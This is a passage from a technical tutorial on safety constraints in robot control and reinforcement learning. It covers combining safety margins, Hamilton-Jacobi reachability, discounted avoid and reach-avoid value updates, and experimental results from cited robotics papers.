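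The main example from Ong and colleagues has eleven robots patrolling two L-shaped regions, with at least four robots in each region at all times. Each L-shape is the intersection of a rectangle, expressed as the minimum of four margins, and a corner, expressed as the maximum of two. Each robot therefore has six margins per region, which makes 132 for eleven robots and two regions. Ong and colleagues compare this with 5,448 combinations for a direct Boolean treatment. That figure counts every group of four or more robots, but groups of exactly four would be enough, and there are only 330 of those per region, so the saving is smaller than the comparison suggests. In simulation, robots with different patrol speeds moved in and out of the regions, and each region always had at least four robots.

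The sorted margin is exact but has kinks wherever two margins swap places in the order. Ong and colleagues avoid using its slope by keeping a separate limit on how fast each original margin may fall. They loosen each limit according to that margin's distance from the r-th largest, so a robot that isn't currently needed to meet the required count is free to leave.

### Units and scale

The sign of an exact minimum doesn't depend on units, but its size does. A gripper with 6 N of force to spare and 0.03 m of clearance has a minimum of 0.03, set by the clearance. If the force is expressed in kilonewtons, the minimum becomes 0.006 and force becomes the active requirement. Units also affect the error of a soft minimum, because κ multiplies every margin. The standard solution is to divide each margin by a positive scale, such as the size of a comfortable reserve. This never changes a margin's sign,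 so the safe region stays the same.

Molnar and Ames suggest passing margins through a function such as tanh, which maps every value to between −1 and 1 and keeps the exponentials within the range a computer can represent. This creates a new difficulty when there are many constraints. In *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments*, Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) fitted a four-legged robot with a laser scanner and treated every scanned point within 3.5 m as an obstacle. A point's margin is positive when the point is outside an ellipse around the robot's body. They divided the margins by 0.9, applied tanh and combined the results using a soft minimum with κ = 8.

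With the merged constraint, the filter took less than 12 microseconds on average for 800 to 1,300 points. But the soft minimum can fall well below the smallest margin. If 1,000 points are all so far away that their scaled margins are 1, the soft minimum with κ = 8 is only 1 − (ln 1000)/8 = 0.14. With more than e⁸ (about 2,980) points, it would be negative everywhere, and the filter would treat open space as a collision. The error is small when one point is near and the others are far, but it grows when the robot faces a flat wall that returns hundreds of similar distances. Thinning out the points, or raising κ in proportion to ln N, where N is the number of points, limits the error.

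### A complete case: swerving on a slippery road

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, applied a combined margin to a real car. The car has to swerve round a stationary obstacle on a road about as slippery as packed snow, where it can still spin even if it misses the obstacle. The paper uses negative numbers for safe states, so the formulas and results below have the opposite sign from those in the paper.

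**Clearance.** The car and the obstacle are both rectangles, 5 m long and 3 m wide. Two rectangles are apart exactly when their shadows on at least one of four axes do not overlap, the axes being the length and width directions of each rectangle. One gap is enough, so the margin is a maximum:

g_env = max over axes a of ( |a · (c_car − c_obs)| − ρ_car(a) − ρ_obs(a) )

Here c is a rectangle's centre and ρ(a) is half the length of its shadow on axis a. If the car and the obstacle point the same way, and the obstacle's centre is 2 m ahead of the car's and 3.4 m to the left, their lengthwise shadows overlap by 3 m but their sideways shadows are 0.4 m apart, so the margin is 0.4 m. If the car turns 10° to the left, its sideways shadow widens and the margin falls to −0.01 m.

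**Stability.** The second margin comes from a linear model of how the car slides sideways and rotates at constant speed:

g_chassis = C_f C_r (l_f + l_r)² + m v² (C_r l_r − C_f l_f)

C_f and C_r are the current stiffnesses of the front and rear tyres, or how much extra sideways force they supply for a little more slip. The distances l_f and l_r run from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles, m is the mass and v is the speed. A negative margin means that a small disturbance grows and the car spins. The test car weighed 2,178 kg, with l_f = 1.526 m and l_r = 1.374 m. At 15 m/s and an illustrative stiffness of 80,000 N per radian at both ends, the margin is about +4.8 × 10¹⁰. If the rear tyres approach their limit and C_r drops to 10,000 N per radian, the margin falls to about −4.6 × 10¹⁰.

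The margin does not detect the opposite failure. If the front tyres lose their grip, with C_f at 10,000 and C_r at 80,000, the margin rises to +5.3 × 10¹⁰, although the car barely responds to the steering wheel. Only the look-ahead can account for this loss of steering, through its effect on the car's path.

**Normalisation and merging.** A clearance of 0.4 and a stability margin of 48 billion cannot share a soft minimum as they stand. The result would follow the clearance until the car was on the verge of spinning and then plunge. Jiang and colleagues divide each margin by a positive scale factor and merge them:

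g = −(1/κ) ln( e^(−κ g_env/σ_env) + e^(−κ g_chassis/σ_chassis) )

With σ_env = 1 m, σ_chassis = 5 × 10¹⁰ and κ = 10, the margins become 0.4 and 0.96, and the combined margin is just under 0.4. The paper does not give its values for κ or the scale factors, which together determine how much stability counts as equal to a metre of clearance.

Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in the test car. Adding mirrored and shifted copies of these runs brought the dataset to about 4.4 million transitions, with roughly 35% of the trajectories ending in a collision. The researchers used this data to train two neural networks to estimate the avoid value of the combined margin, one for states and one for state-action pairs.

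A network trained only on recordings can badly overrate actions that no driver tried. Jiang and colleagues therefore fit the state's value to the recorded actions instead of searching over all actions for the best one. They weight errors by 0.8 when an action is safer than the current estimate and by 0.2 when it is less safe. If two equally common actions had values of 1 and 0, the fitted value would be 0.8, close to the better action's value. Their theory defines the value for the worst possible disturbance, but the training target uses the next state that the car actually reached, so the learned value reflects only disturbances that occurred in the tests.

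As expected, the learned unsafe region stretches further along the road as speed rises from 10 to 15 m/s, and it becomes lopsided when the car is at an angle.

**Training the policy.** The policy controls only the steering, while a separate controller holds the speed. The policy earns reward for staying near the centre of the lane, pointing straight ahead and steering gently, with a bonus for reaching a point beyond the obstacle. The avoid value V sets a cost that is zero while V is positive, rises in proportion to how far V falls below zero, and is capped at 1.

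This makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process, with a limit of 1.0 on the expected discounted cost. Because the limit is positive, a policy can still spend a few steps outside the learned safe set. Jiang and colleagues solve the problem with soft actor-critic and a Lagrange multiplier, which they adjust by a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule. Like the simple scheme, the rule responds to accumulated violations, but it also responds to the current violation and to whether the cost is rising.

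They trained three versions in simulation and averaged the results over ten random seeds:

| Version | No collision | Reached the goal | Lowest avoid value | Mean steering angle (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 0.019 | 0.093 |
| Current margin instead of avoid value | 100% | 70% | 0.001 | 0.103 |
| Simple multiplier instead of PID | 100% | 90% | 0.017 | 0.115 |

Reaching the goal also required staying on the road and keeping a reasonable heading. No version hit the obstacle, so the benefit of looking ahead appeared in the recovery afterwards. The combined margin did not include the road edges, and only a penalty in the reward discouraged crossing them. With ten seeds, the gap between 90% and 100% may be a single run. The lowest avoid value is also not an independent measure, because it comes from the same network that trained two of the three versions.

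On the real car, Jiang and colleagues compared the full method with a conventional planner and tracking controller at about 15 m/s, with the car's electronic stability control switched off:

| Measure | Full method | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest avoid value | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Lowest clearance margin | 1.148 | 1.039 |
| Lowest stability margin | 3.966 | 2.563 |
| Peak sideways speed (m/s) | 0.67 | 1.24 |
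| Peak rotation rate (°/s) | 15.5 | 32.1 |
| Peak steering angle (°) | 4.96 | 11.25 |

The learned policy steered less than half as far and still kept more room. This comparison covers one manoeuvre and tests the whole system. None of the experiments isolates the combining step, for example by training with clearance alone or with two separate costs.

### What one number hides

The last table also shows how taking the minimum discards information. If both margins are on the common scale, clearance was the smaller one in both drives. The combined margin would then improve by about 10% and not reflect the 55% gain in stability. An engineer who sees only the combined margin can't tell which requirement is close to failing. Logging every margin alongside the combined one solves this with almost no overhead, and with a soft minimum the weights w_i show how much each requirement contributes.

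Priorities among the margins are harder to express. Suppose a car has to violate either its pedestrian margin or its lane margin. Staying in its lane gives a pedestrian margin of −0.1 m and a lane margin of +0.5 m, while swerving gives +0.3 m and −0.4 m. Maximising the minimum margin keeps the car in its lane, where it hits the pedestrian, because −0.1 is greater than −0.4. Dividing the lane margin by 10 turns its −0.4 into −0.04 and reverses the choice. The scale factors therefore act as priorities when no option is fully safe, even though they don't affect which states count as safe. Scaling doesn't reliably enforce a strict order, since a large enough lane violation would still outweigh a small injury.

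Merging can also lose geometric information. Arslan and Atanasov compute a zone around a robot from which it can safely pick its next goal. With separate margins, each obstacle contributes a straight boundary, and together these boundaries enclose an obstacle-free region. A merged function contributes only one straight boundary, which cannot enclose a region. Their comparison of sharpness values also shows the usual trade-off. At κ = 2, the soft minimum misclassified whether the robot's own position was safe. At κ = 10, it classified the position correctly but still gave inaccurate distances. At κ = 100, the distances were accurate but the slope changed abruptly.

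However, a single constraint is much easier to compute with. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) merges several barrier functions so that an explicit formula can correct the agent's action, which avoids solving an optimisation problem at each step and passing gradients through it during training. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) uses the soft minimum to reduce the number of constraints in its filter. Separate constraints also don't guarantee that any one action satisfies them all. Similarly, a robot may be able to avoid either of two obstacles but not both. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) raises this problem for safe sets computed one obstacle at a time.

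Merging therefore suits requirements that must all hold at every moment and are about equally serious to violate, such as clearances from several walls. Limits on a total, such as energy use, should stay outside the minimum, as should preferences that the agent may give up in an emergency, such as keeping to the centre of the lane.

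## Computing the avoid value: can the agent stay safe forever?

Once an engineer has merged the requirements into one margin g, the avoid value, or worst margin under the best policy, is

V_A(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of g(s_t) ]

Here s₀ = s, and s_t is the state t steps later. The safe set contains the states where V_A is zero or positive. Nobody can try every policy over an endless future, so practical methods break the problem into single steps.

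### From one step to the whole future

The Bellman equation for the worst margin now needs only a choice of action. No action can change the current margin, so the agent should move to the next state with the highest avoid value:

V_A(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions a of V_A(s′) }

For the car that approaches a wall with brakes of 2 m/s², the solution is

V_A(d, v) = d − v²/4

which is the room left after braking to a stop. At 6 m/s, it is +1 at 10 m from the wall and −1 at 8 m.

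We can check the first value using one-second steps. If the car brakes, it travels 5 m and slows to 4 m/s, and the value there is 5 − 4 = 1. If it coasts, it ends up 4 m from the wall, still moving at 6 m/s, where the value is −5. Braking gives the higher value, and the smaller of 10 and 1 is 1, so the equation holds. The values also determine the policy, because the safest action is the one that leads to the highest next value.

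An algorithm can find V_A by starting from V = g and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass extends the look-ahead by one step:

| Look-ahead | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 10 m, 6 m/s | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Car at 8 m, 6 m/s | 8 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A short look-ahead gives a value that is too high, and more passes can only lower it. After three seconds the car has stopped, and the value no longer changes.

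### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a differential equation. Jang and Xiao write it for a look-ahead of τ seconds:

min{ g(s) − V, max over a of ∇V · f(s, a) − ∂V/∂τ } = 0, with V(s, 0) = g(s)

The function f gives the rate of change of each state variable, and ∇V contains the slope of V in each of those variables. The first term keeps V from exceeding g. The second term must be zero wherever V is below g. In those states, once the look-ahead is long enough for V to settle, ∂V/∂τ is zero and the best action holds V constant.

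The car's value passes this test. Its slopes are 1 in distance and −v/2 in speed. Under full braking, distance changes at −v and speed at −2, so V changes at −v + (−v/2)(−2) = 0. V falls under any weaker braking.

Most value functions have creases where the slope is undefined, for example where passing an obstacle on the left or the right is equally good. Mathematicians therefore use the viscosity solution, whose definition also restricts which creases are allowed, so that only the true value function satisfies it.

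### Disturbances as an opponent

Wind, slopes and other drivers also affect the next state. Reachability analysis usually treats them as an opponent who tries to cause a failure. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use the recursion

V_A(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over w of V_A(s′) }

where w is the disturbance, which must stay within known limits. Suppose a downhill slope can cancel up to 0.5 m/s² of the car's braking. In the worst case the car slows at 1.5 m/s², so its value is d − v²/3. At 10 m and 6 m/s this is 10 − 12 = −2, and a state that was safe on level ground no longer is.

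The order of max and min can change the value. Suppose a car must pass a pedestrian on the left or right while the pedestrian also steps left or right. The margin is +1 if they choose different sides and −1 if they choose the same side. The value is −1 if the pedestrian moves second and +1 if the car does. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) lets the disturbance depend on the action already chosen. With this cautious order, the safe set contains only states that some policy can keep safe against every allowed disturbance.

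Treating disturbances as random and averaging over them gives a different answer. If an action leads to a final margin of 1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01, the average is +0.98, and its sign conceals the failure. Ganai and colleagues consider such an average unsuitable for hard constraints. They describe an alternative that replaces the margin with a failure indicator:

p(s) = 1 in the failure set, and otherwise p(s) = min over a of the expected p(s′)

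The result is the lowest achievable probability of ever failing. It is meaningful under randomness, but doesn't show how much room is left.

### Where grids give out

The classical way to solve these equations is to store V at regularly spaced points and update every point until the values converge. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points. Five variables need 10 billion, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and six need 4 terabytes. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five continuous variables, and Ganai and colleagues at six. A standard model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has ten or more variables.

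Grids remain useful as a reference for testing other methods on small problems. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to estimate the value from experience, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the plain recursion is a poor training target.

### Why learning needs a discount

Ordinary Q-learning recovers from bad initial guesses because its update is a contraction, which means each pass shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses by a fixed factor. The plain safety update has no such factor. Suppose a car is parked 8 m from the wall, so its true value is 8, but the current guess is −10 for every state. The update returns min{8, −10} = −10, and repeating it never corrects the error. Starting from V = g avoids this on a grid, but a neural network can produce values that are too low at any time during training.

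Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this by mixing in the current margin:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

If two guesses differ at the next state, the update now shrinks that difference to at most γ times its size. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, the first pass raises the guess from −10 to 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.2, and the error falls below 0.1 after 50 passes. With γ = 0.99, reaching that error takes 517 passes. The update still contracts against an opponent, and Rao and colleagues prove this for any fixed pair of control and disturbance policies.

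A learning algorithm needs only recorded transitions. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

y = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

According to Ganai and colleagues' survey, Fisac and colleagues used the resulting value to train policies for the lunar lander and for a simulated running robot with 18 state variables. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) also uses this formula as the target for training one safety value for several two-armed robots.

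### The discounted value is too optimistic

Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ it ends immediately, and the current margin becomes the score. Episodes that end before the crash therefore raise the discounted value.

A simple chain of states shows how large the error can be. The margin is 1 for k steps and −1 forever after, and no action changes this. The exact avoid value is −1 at every state in the chain. Let V_k be the discounted value k steps before the crash. Then V₀ = −1, and because V_{k−1} is never above 1, the update becomes

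V_k = (1 − γ) + γ V_{k−1}

The gap between V_k and 1 starts at 2 and shrinks by a factor of γ with every step away from the crash, so

V_k = 1 − 2γᵏ

With γ = 0.99, V_k turns positive at k = 69, so a state counts as safe even though a crash is certain in 69 steps. If the controller runs at 100 steps per second, that crash is only 0.69 seconds away.

If the margin before the crash is m instead of 1, the same argument gives V_k = m − (m + 1)γᵏ. The table lists the smallest number of steps at which the doomed state gets a positive value:

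| Margin before the crash | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 179 | 1,791 |
| 1 | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| 5 | 2 | 19 | 183 |

With a margin of 5, the mistake begins at 19 steps for γ = 0.99. The failure set and the exact safe set are the same in every row, but the discounted safe set changes with the size of the margins relative to the depth of the violation. Multiplying g by the same constant everywhere doesn't change the discounted safe set, because V scales by the same factor. Capping the margin reduces the error because it shrinks only the safe side. Rescaling one requirement within a merged margin can also move the discounted boundary.

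Discounting can raise the computed value above V_A(s) but never lower it, because it mixes in the current margin g(s), which is never below V_A(s). If computed exactly, the discounted safe set therefore contains every truly safe state plus some from which failure is unavoidable. This is the wrong direction of error for a safety constraint, and Hsu and colleagues point out that the discounted value for reach-avoid problems errs on the cautious side instead.

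Discounting also affects the braking car, which needs 9 m to stop from 6 m/s. With time steps of 0.1 s, the discounted value is already positive from a distance of 3.8 m at γ = 0.9, 8.1 m at γ = 0.99 and 8.9 m at γ = 0.999.

An earlier formulation by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, discounts differently. In the version that Ganai and colleagues give, with signs converted, the update is

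V(s) = min{ g(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }

On the chain this gives −γᵏ, which is negative at any distance but only −0.007 at 500 steps with γ = 0.99. Every state that can stay safe forever has a value of exactly 0, so a small error in a neural network can flip the sign of either value. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) criticise this formulation in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* because it gives late failures less weight, so the computed set can be too large or too small at any fixed discount. Ganai and colleagues report that the 2019 update has the tighter contraction, which can speed up learning.

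### Raising the discount factor during training

The usual remedy is to start with a low γ and raise it towards 1. A low γ quickly removes the effect of bad initial guesses, and raising it extends the look-ahead. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value converges to the exact one.

The chain also shows how large the final γ must be. Recognising a crash k steps away requires γᵏ to be at least m/(m + 1), where m is the margin. With a margin of 5 and a crash 200 steps away, γ must be about 0.9991 or higher. Each pass then removes less than 0.1% of the remaining error, so recognising more distant crashes makes learning slower. As Solanki and colleagues note, the contraction disappears at γ = 1.

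How much discounting matters depends on the system. In a case study with four state variables, *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) found similar safe-set boundaries with and without discounting.

### Other ways to look far ahead

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, separate the length of the look-ahead from the strength of the contraction. For each recorded state, their algorithm builds a target as follows, with signs converted:

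1. Draw a random number of steps n, with an average of 1/(1 − λ).
2. Take the smallest of the next n recorded margins.
3. With probability δⁿ, also include the current value estimate for the state n steps ahead in the minimum.

Because the algorithm sometimes leaves out its own estimate, the update is a contraction for any δ below 1. As λ approaches 1, the result approaches the exact value. With λ and δ both at 0.99, a pass roughly halves the error, while the discounted update at γ = 0.99 reduces it by 1%. On the chain with a margin of 1, a doomed state first gets a positive value at 167 steps instead of 69.

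Chen and colleagues tested this on a humanoid robot. In simulation on flat ground, their value missed 0.2% of the states that led to a loss of balance, while the discounted one-step update missed 49% after the same amount of training. They attribute the difference to the one-step update carrying information about a fall back only one step at a time. The advantage was smaller on the real robot, where the best setting had an average look-ahead of two steps. They suspect that noisy sensors made distant events hard to predict. The method also evaluates a given policy instead of searching for the safest one, so it can reject states from which a better policy could stay safe.

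Feng and colleagues avoid discounting by choosing a fixed end time and working backwards. With no time left, the value is g. The plain recursion then gives the value at each earlier step, so the method doesn't need a contraction. They divide the period into windows and train a separate network for each, starting with the last. They freeze each trained network and use it as the starting point for the window before.

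For many robots, the safest response pushes each control to one of its limits. The method therefore simulates both limits, compares the values of the resulting states and trains a policy network to copy the better choice. It handles the disturbance the same way, except that it picks the worse choice. In a task where a quadrotor with 13 state variables had to pass through a gate, the method wrongly rated 0.14% of failing states as safe, compared with 68% for a reinforcement learning method that trained the controller and the disturbance against each other. It also worked on an artificial problem with 80 variables. However, some tasks need control settings between the limits, and the value covers safety only during the chosen period.

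Solanki and colleagues return to a sum over time, but theirs never rewards safe states. In their formulation, adapted here to avoidance, the agent receives 0 outside the failure set and a negative amount inside it. The sum is negative exactly when failure within the period is unavoidable, and discounting can't change its sign because every weight is positive. This resembles the case Massiani and colleagues identified, where the task reward is zero and any penalty works. But every safe state has the same value of 0, so the value no longer shows how large the safety margin is. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) is also aimed at finding a contractive update that leaves the reachable set unchanged.

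### One model for changing obstacles

Each of these methods computes a value for one margin function g. If somebody moves a shelf in a warehouse, g changes and the computation has to start again. In November 2026, Jang and Xiao presented a network that takes the obstacles as an input, so one training run covers many layouts.

The cap on the margin makes this feasible, because obstacles beyond a certain distance can't affect the value. The network reads only the disks within that distance, up to six, with positions measured from the robot. If there are more than six, the program merges pairs into larger disks that cover both, which can only shrink the safe set.

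The network is also designed to make its errors on the safe side. Instead of solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, Jang and Xiao look for a subsolution, a function W that satisfies two inequalities:

W(s, τ) ≤ g(s) everywhere

max over a of ∇W · f(s, a) − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0 wherever W ≥ 0

Suppose W is positive at the robot's current state. The second inequality means that some action keeps W from falling as time runs down, so W stays positive until the end of the look-ahead. The first inequality means that g is at least as large as W, so the robot never enters the failure set. A subsolution is therefore positive only at safe states, though it may not be positive at all of them.

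Training a network to satisfy the original equation gives no such protection. The training loss checks the equation at sampled points, which almost never fall exactly on a crease, so a function with the wrong creases can pass this check. Jang and Xiao prove that if a function meets the starting condition and satisfies the equation everywhere except on such creases, it is never below the true value, so any errors it makes are optimistic.

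The network's structure enforces the first inequality. Like the network of Manda and colleagues, it can only lower the composed margin, which here is a soft minimum of the distances to the obstacles. Training raises W as far as possible while penalising violations of the second inequality. The program also searches for obstacle layouts with the worst violations and adds them to the training data. This search cut the violation rate on new layouts from about 0.22% to 0.08%.

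Jang and Xiao tested the model on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with a look-ahead of one second. In nine kinds of layout that needed no merging, the model correctly classified between 96.7% and 99.9% of the true safe set as safe. It classified no unsafe state as safe beyond the tolerance of the reference grid, and no test drive ended in a collision. Each of the six competing methods classified some unsafe states as safe in at least one layout, and their highest collision rates ranged from 0.6% to 14.6%.

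The model took 5.2 hours to train, then 0.03 to 10 milliseconds to prepare for a new layout. Re-solving the problem on a grid took 53 to 248 milliseconds. DeepReach, an established method that trains a network on the equation for one layout at a time, needed 10 to 48 minutes per layout to eliminate unsafe claims, and up to 0.7% of its test drives still ended in collisions.

Merging obstacles made the model more conservative. In three crowded settings, it classified 86% to 94% of the safe set as safe. Two of 48,000 drives among eight disks ended in a collision. In one cluttered layout, the model classified some unsafe states as safe. These states all involved merged disks larger than any in the training data, and a range check at run time detects such cases.

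A grid solution was out of reach for a quadrotor with ten state variables, so Jang and Xiao compared the model with a set of states from which sampled controls avoided every obstacle:

| Setting | Share of reference set recognised | Collisions: conditioned model | Collisions: DeepReach, trained per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few obstacles | 99.5% | 0.004% | 0.10% |
| Many obstacles | 79.3% | 0.16% | 0.29% |
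| Large room | 96.4% | 0.025% | 13.2% |

The guarantee for subsolutions doesn't fully carry over to the trained network, because training only penalises violations of the second inequality and the soft minimum is slightly smoothed. The method also assumes known dynamics without disturbances, and it looks only one second ahead, in which time the simulated car can turn by at most 63°. A state the model correctly rates as safe for one second may still be outside the true safe set. The test drives also lasted one second, so they could not detect such cases.

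## Reach-avoid: getting to a goal without failing first

A robot that stays parked in open space has a high avoid value but makes no deliveries. Most tasks also require what Hsu and colleagues call liveness, the eventual completion of a goal. In a reach-avoid problem, the agent must reach the goal region without first entering the failure set.

Three sets of states matter here:

- The reach set contains the states from which some policy enters the goal region at some time, whatever else happens.
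- The safe set contains the states from which some policy avoids failure forever.
- The reach-avoid set contains the states from which a single policy enters the goal region at some time t, with no failure at any step up to and including t.

### Reading the value from the inside out

The reach-avoid value is positive exactly on the reach-avoid set:

V_RA(s) = max over policies of [ max over t ≥ 0 of min{ l(s_t), min over k ≤ t of g(s_k) } ]

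Here l is the target margin and g the safety margin. The formula is easiest to read on a single run:

| Step t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin g | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Target margin l | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Smallest g so far | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Smaller of that and l | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The innermost minimum is the worst safety margin so far. Taking the smaller of this margin and l gives the score the run would get if the task ended at that step. The maximum over t selects the step with the highest score, which is step 3 with a score of 0.5. The failure at step 4 has no effect because the agent had already reached the goal. If g had been −1 at step 2, the running minimum would have stayed at −1 or lower after that, and reaching the goal later could not have made the score positive. The outermost maximum selects the policy with the highest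 score.

The value can never exceed the largest target margin. In the particle task, where a point always climbs and must reach a box without touching obstacles, a unit-square target has a margin of 0.5 at its centre, so V_RA is at most 0.5. Hsu and colleagues observed that the learned value was the same wherever the particle could still reach the centre of the target. Extra clearance from obstacles raises a path's score only up to this limit. An engineer who wants wider clearances can multiply the target margin l by a constant greater than 1, which raises the limit without changing any signs.

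With a fixed deadline, the task must also specify whether the agent has to reach the goal by the deadline or be in it at the deadline. *Back to Base* (2025), which uses reach-avoid safety filters for safe resets, defines both versions and notes that the set of states that can succeed under "at" lies inside the set for "by". The particle could pass through its target early and be far above it when time runs out, which would satisfy only "by". The maximum over t in V_RA corresponds to "by".

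### The Bellman equation

To get a one-step recursion, separate ending now from ending later. If the task ends now, the score is min{l(s), g(s)}. If it ends later, the current safety margin still counts, and the rest is the same problem from the next state. The agent takes the better option:

V_RA(s) = max{ min{ l(s), g(s) }, min{ g(s), max over a of V_RA(s′) } }

Both options contain a minimum with g(s), so it can be moved outside, just as "(A and B) or (A and C)" equals "A and (B or C)":

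V_RA(s) = min{ g(s), max{ l(s), max over a of V_RA(s′) } }

In words, the agent must not be failing now, and it must either be in the goal or have an action that leads to a state from which it can succeed. If the agent faces an opponent, the inner maximum becomes a maximum over the agent's actions of the minimum over the opponent's disturbances. Hsu and colleagues trained both players of their pursuit game this way.

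### Why the reach-avoid set is not an overlap

Computing the reach set and the safe set separately and keeping the states that belong to both does not give the reach-avoid set. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons, and a small graph illustrates each. In both graphs, g is −1 in the hazard or the cliff and 1 elsewhere, and l is 1 in the goal and −1 elsewhere.

**The controls may conflict.** A robot can wait in a bay forever, or it can drive through a hazard to the goal, where it can stay:

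bay ← start → hazard → goal

| State | In the reach set | In the safe set | V_RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | yes | −1 |
| Bay | no | yes | −1 |
| Hazard | yes | no | −1 |
| Goal | yes | yes | 1 |

The start is in both sets because driving right reaches the goal and turning left stays safe. No policy does both, so using the overlap as the reach-avoid set would wrongly include the start.

**A doomed state may reach the goal first.** In the other graph, every path ends at a cliff, but it passes through the goal on the way:

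start → goal → cliff

| State | In the reach set | In the safe set | V_RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yes | no | 1 |
| Goal | yes | no | 1 |
| Cliff | no | no | −1 |

Here the overlap is empty, although the agent succeeds from two of the three states. The particle task has the same structure. The particle can't stop climbing, so it always eventually leaves the top of its domain, which counts as a failure. Its safe set is therefore empty, and an avoid-only constraint would reject every state, including those directly below the target.

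Hsu and colleagues point out that this case is useful for requirements with preconditions. For example, an engineer may want to keep a car out of an intersection until it reaches a position where any conflicting traffic can see it.

### A discount that errs towards caution

The plain recursion is a poor training target here for the same reason as in pure avoidance, but the consequences are worse. For the bay in the conflict graph, it becomes

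V = min{ 1, max{ −1, V } }

and every number from −1 to 1 is a solution. If a learner starts with a guess of +1 for the bay, no amount of updating corrects it, and the start inherits the error. The robot would then wait in the bay forever while its value function rated the task as achievable.

In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) construct such a false solution for a system with one state variable. The system must get below −1 while staying above −2, and the further it is from zero, the faster it drifts away. The true reach-avoid set runs from −2 to 0.5. At 0.5, the drift and the worst disturbance together cancel the best control, so the state does not move and the value is −1.5. Just below 0.5, the system reaches the goal and the value is about +0.5. Even the correct solution therefore has a jump at 0.5, which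 makes it hard to fit with a neural network.

Hsu and colleagues' discounted update, with signs converted, is

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ l(s), g(s) } + γ min{ g(s), max{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

As before, γ is the probability that the episode continues. If the episode ends now, the agent gets credit only if it is in the goal and not failing.

The update is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most ε at every state, their best next values also differ by at most ε, because the best action under one guess is worth at most ε less under the other. Taking the maximum with l(s) and then the minimum with g(s) can't widen the gap, since each operation either preserves a difference or reduces it. Multiplying by γ shrinks the gap to at most γε. The (1 − γ) term doesn't depend on the guess, so it cancels. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution, which for the bay is the correct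 value, −1.

The error can only lower the value, because the added term, min{l, g}, is the score for ending now, which is never higher than the score for having the choice to continue. Hsu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sets in their conservativeness theorem. At any γ below 1, every state with a positive discounted value belongs to the true reach-avoid set. Raising γ can only add states, and the set approaches the true one as γ approaches 1 if the value function meets the conditions described earlier and the true set has an interior.

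A chain of states shows the size of the error. Let the goal be k steps away, with g = 1 throughout and l = −1 until arrival, when it becomes 1. At the goal V₀ = 1, and before it the update becomes

V_k = −(1 − γ) + γ V_{k−1}

so the gap between V_k and −1 starts at 2 and shrinks by a factor of γ per step:

V_k = −1 + 2γᵏ

This is the mirror image of the avoid chain, where a crash k steps away had a discounted value of 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99:

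| Steps to the crash or goal | Certain crash, avoid value (exact: −1) | Reachable goal, reach-avoid value (exact: +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.81 | +0.81 |
| 69 | +0.0003 | −0.0003 |
| 200 | +0.73 | −0.73 |

From 69 steps onwards, both values have the wrong sign. The avoid value classifies a state as safe when failure is unavoidable, while the reach-avoid value classifies a state as unsafe when the agent would have succeeded from it. In a safety constraint, the first error leads to a crash and the second reduces performance.

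The scale of the target margin l also matters. If l reaches only 0.5 inside the goal and is −5 all the way there, the value with γ = 0.99 turns negative 10 steps from the goal. Clipping l from below at −0.5 extends this to 69 steps without changing which states count as the goal, but distant states then all have the same margin.

### The learning rule

A Q-learning agent that takes action a in state s and arrives in s′ should move Q(s, a) towards

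y = (1 − γ) min{ l(s), g(s) } + γ min{ g(s), max{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) } }

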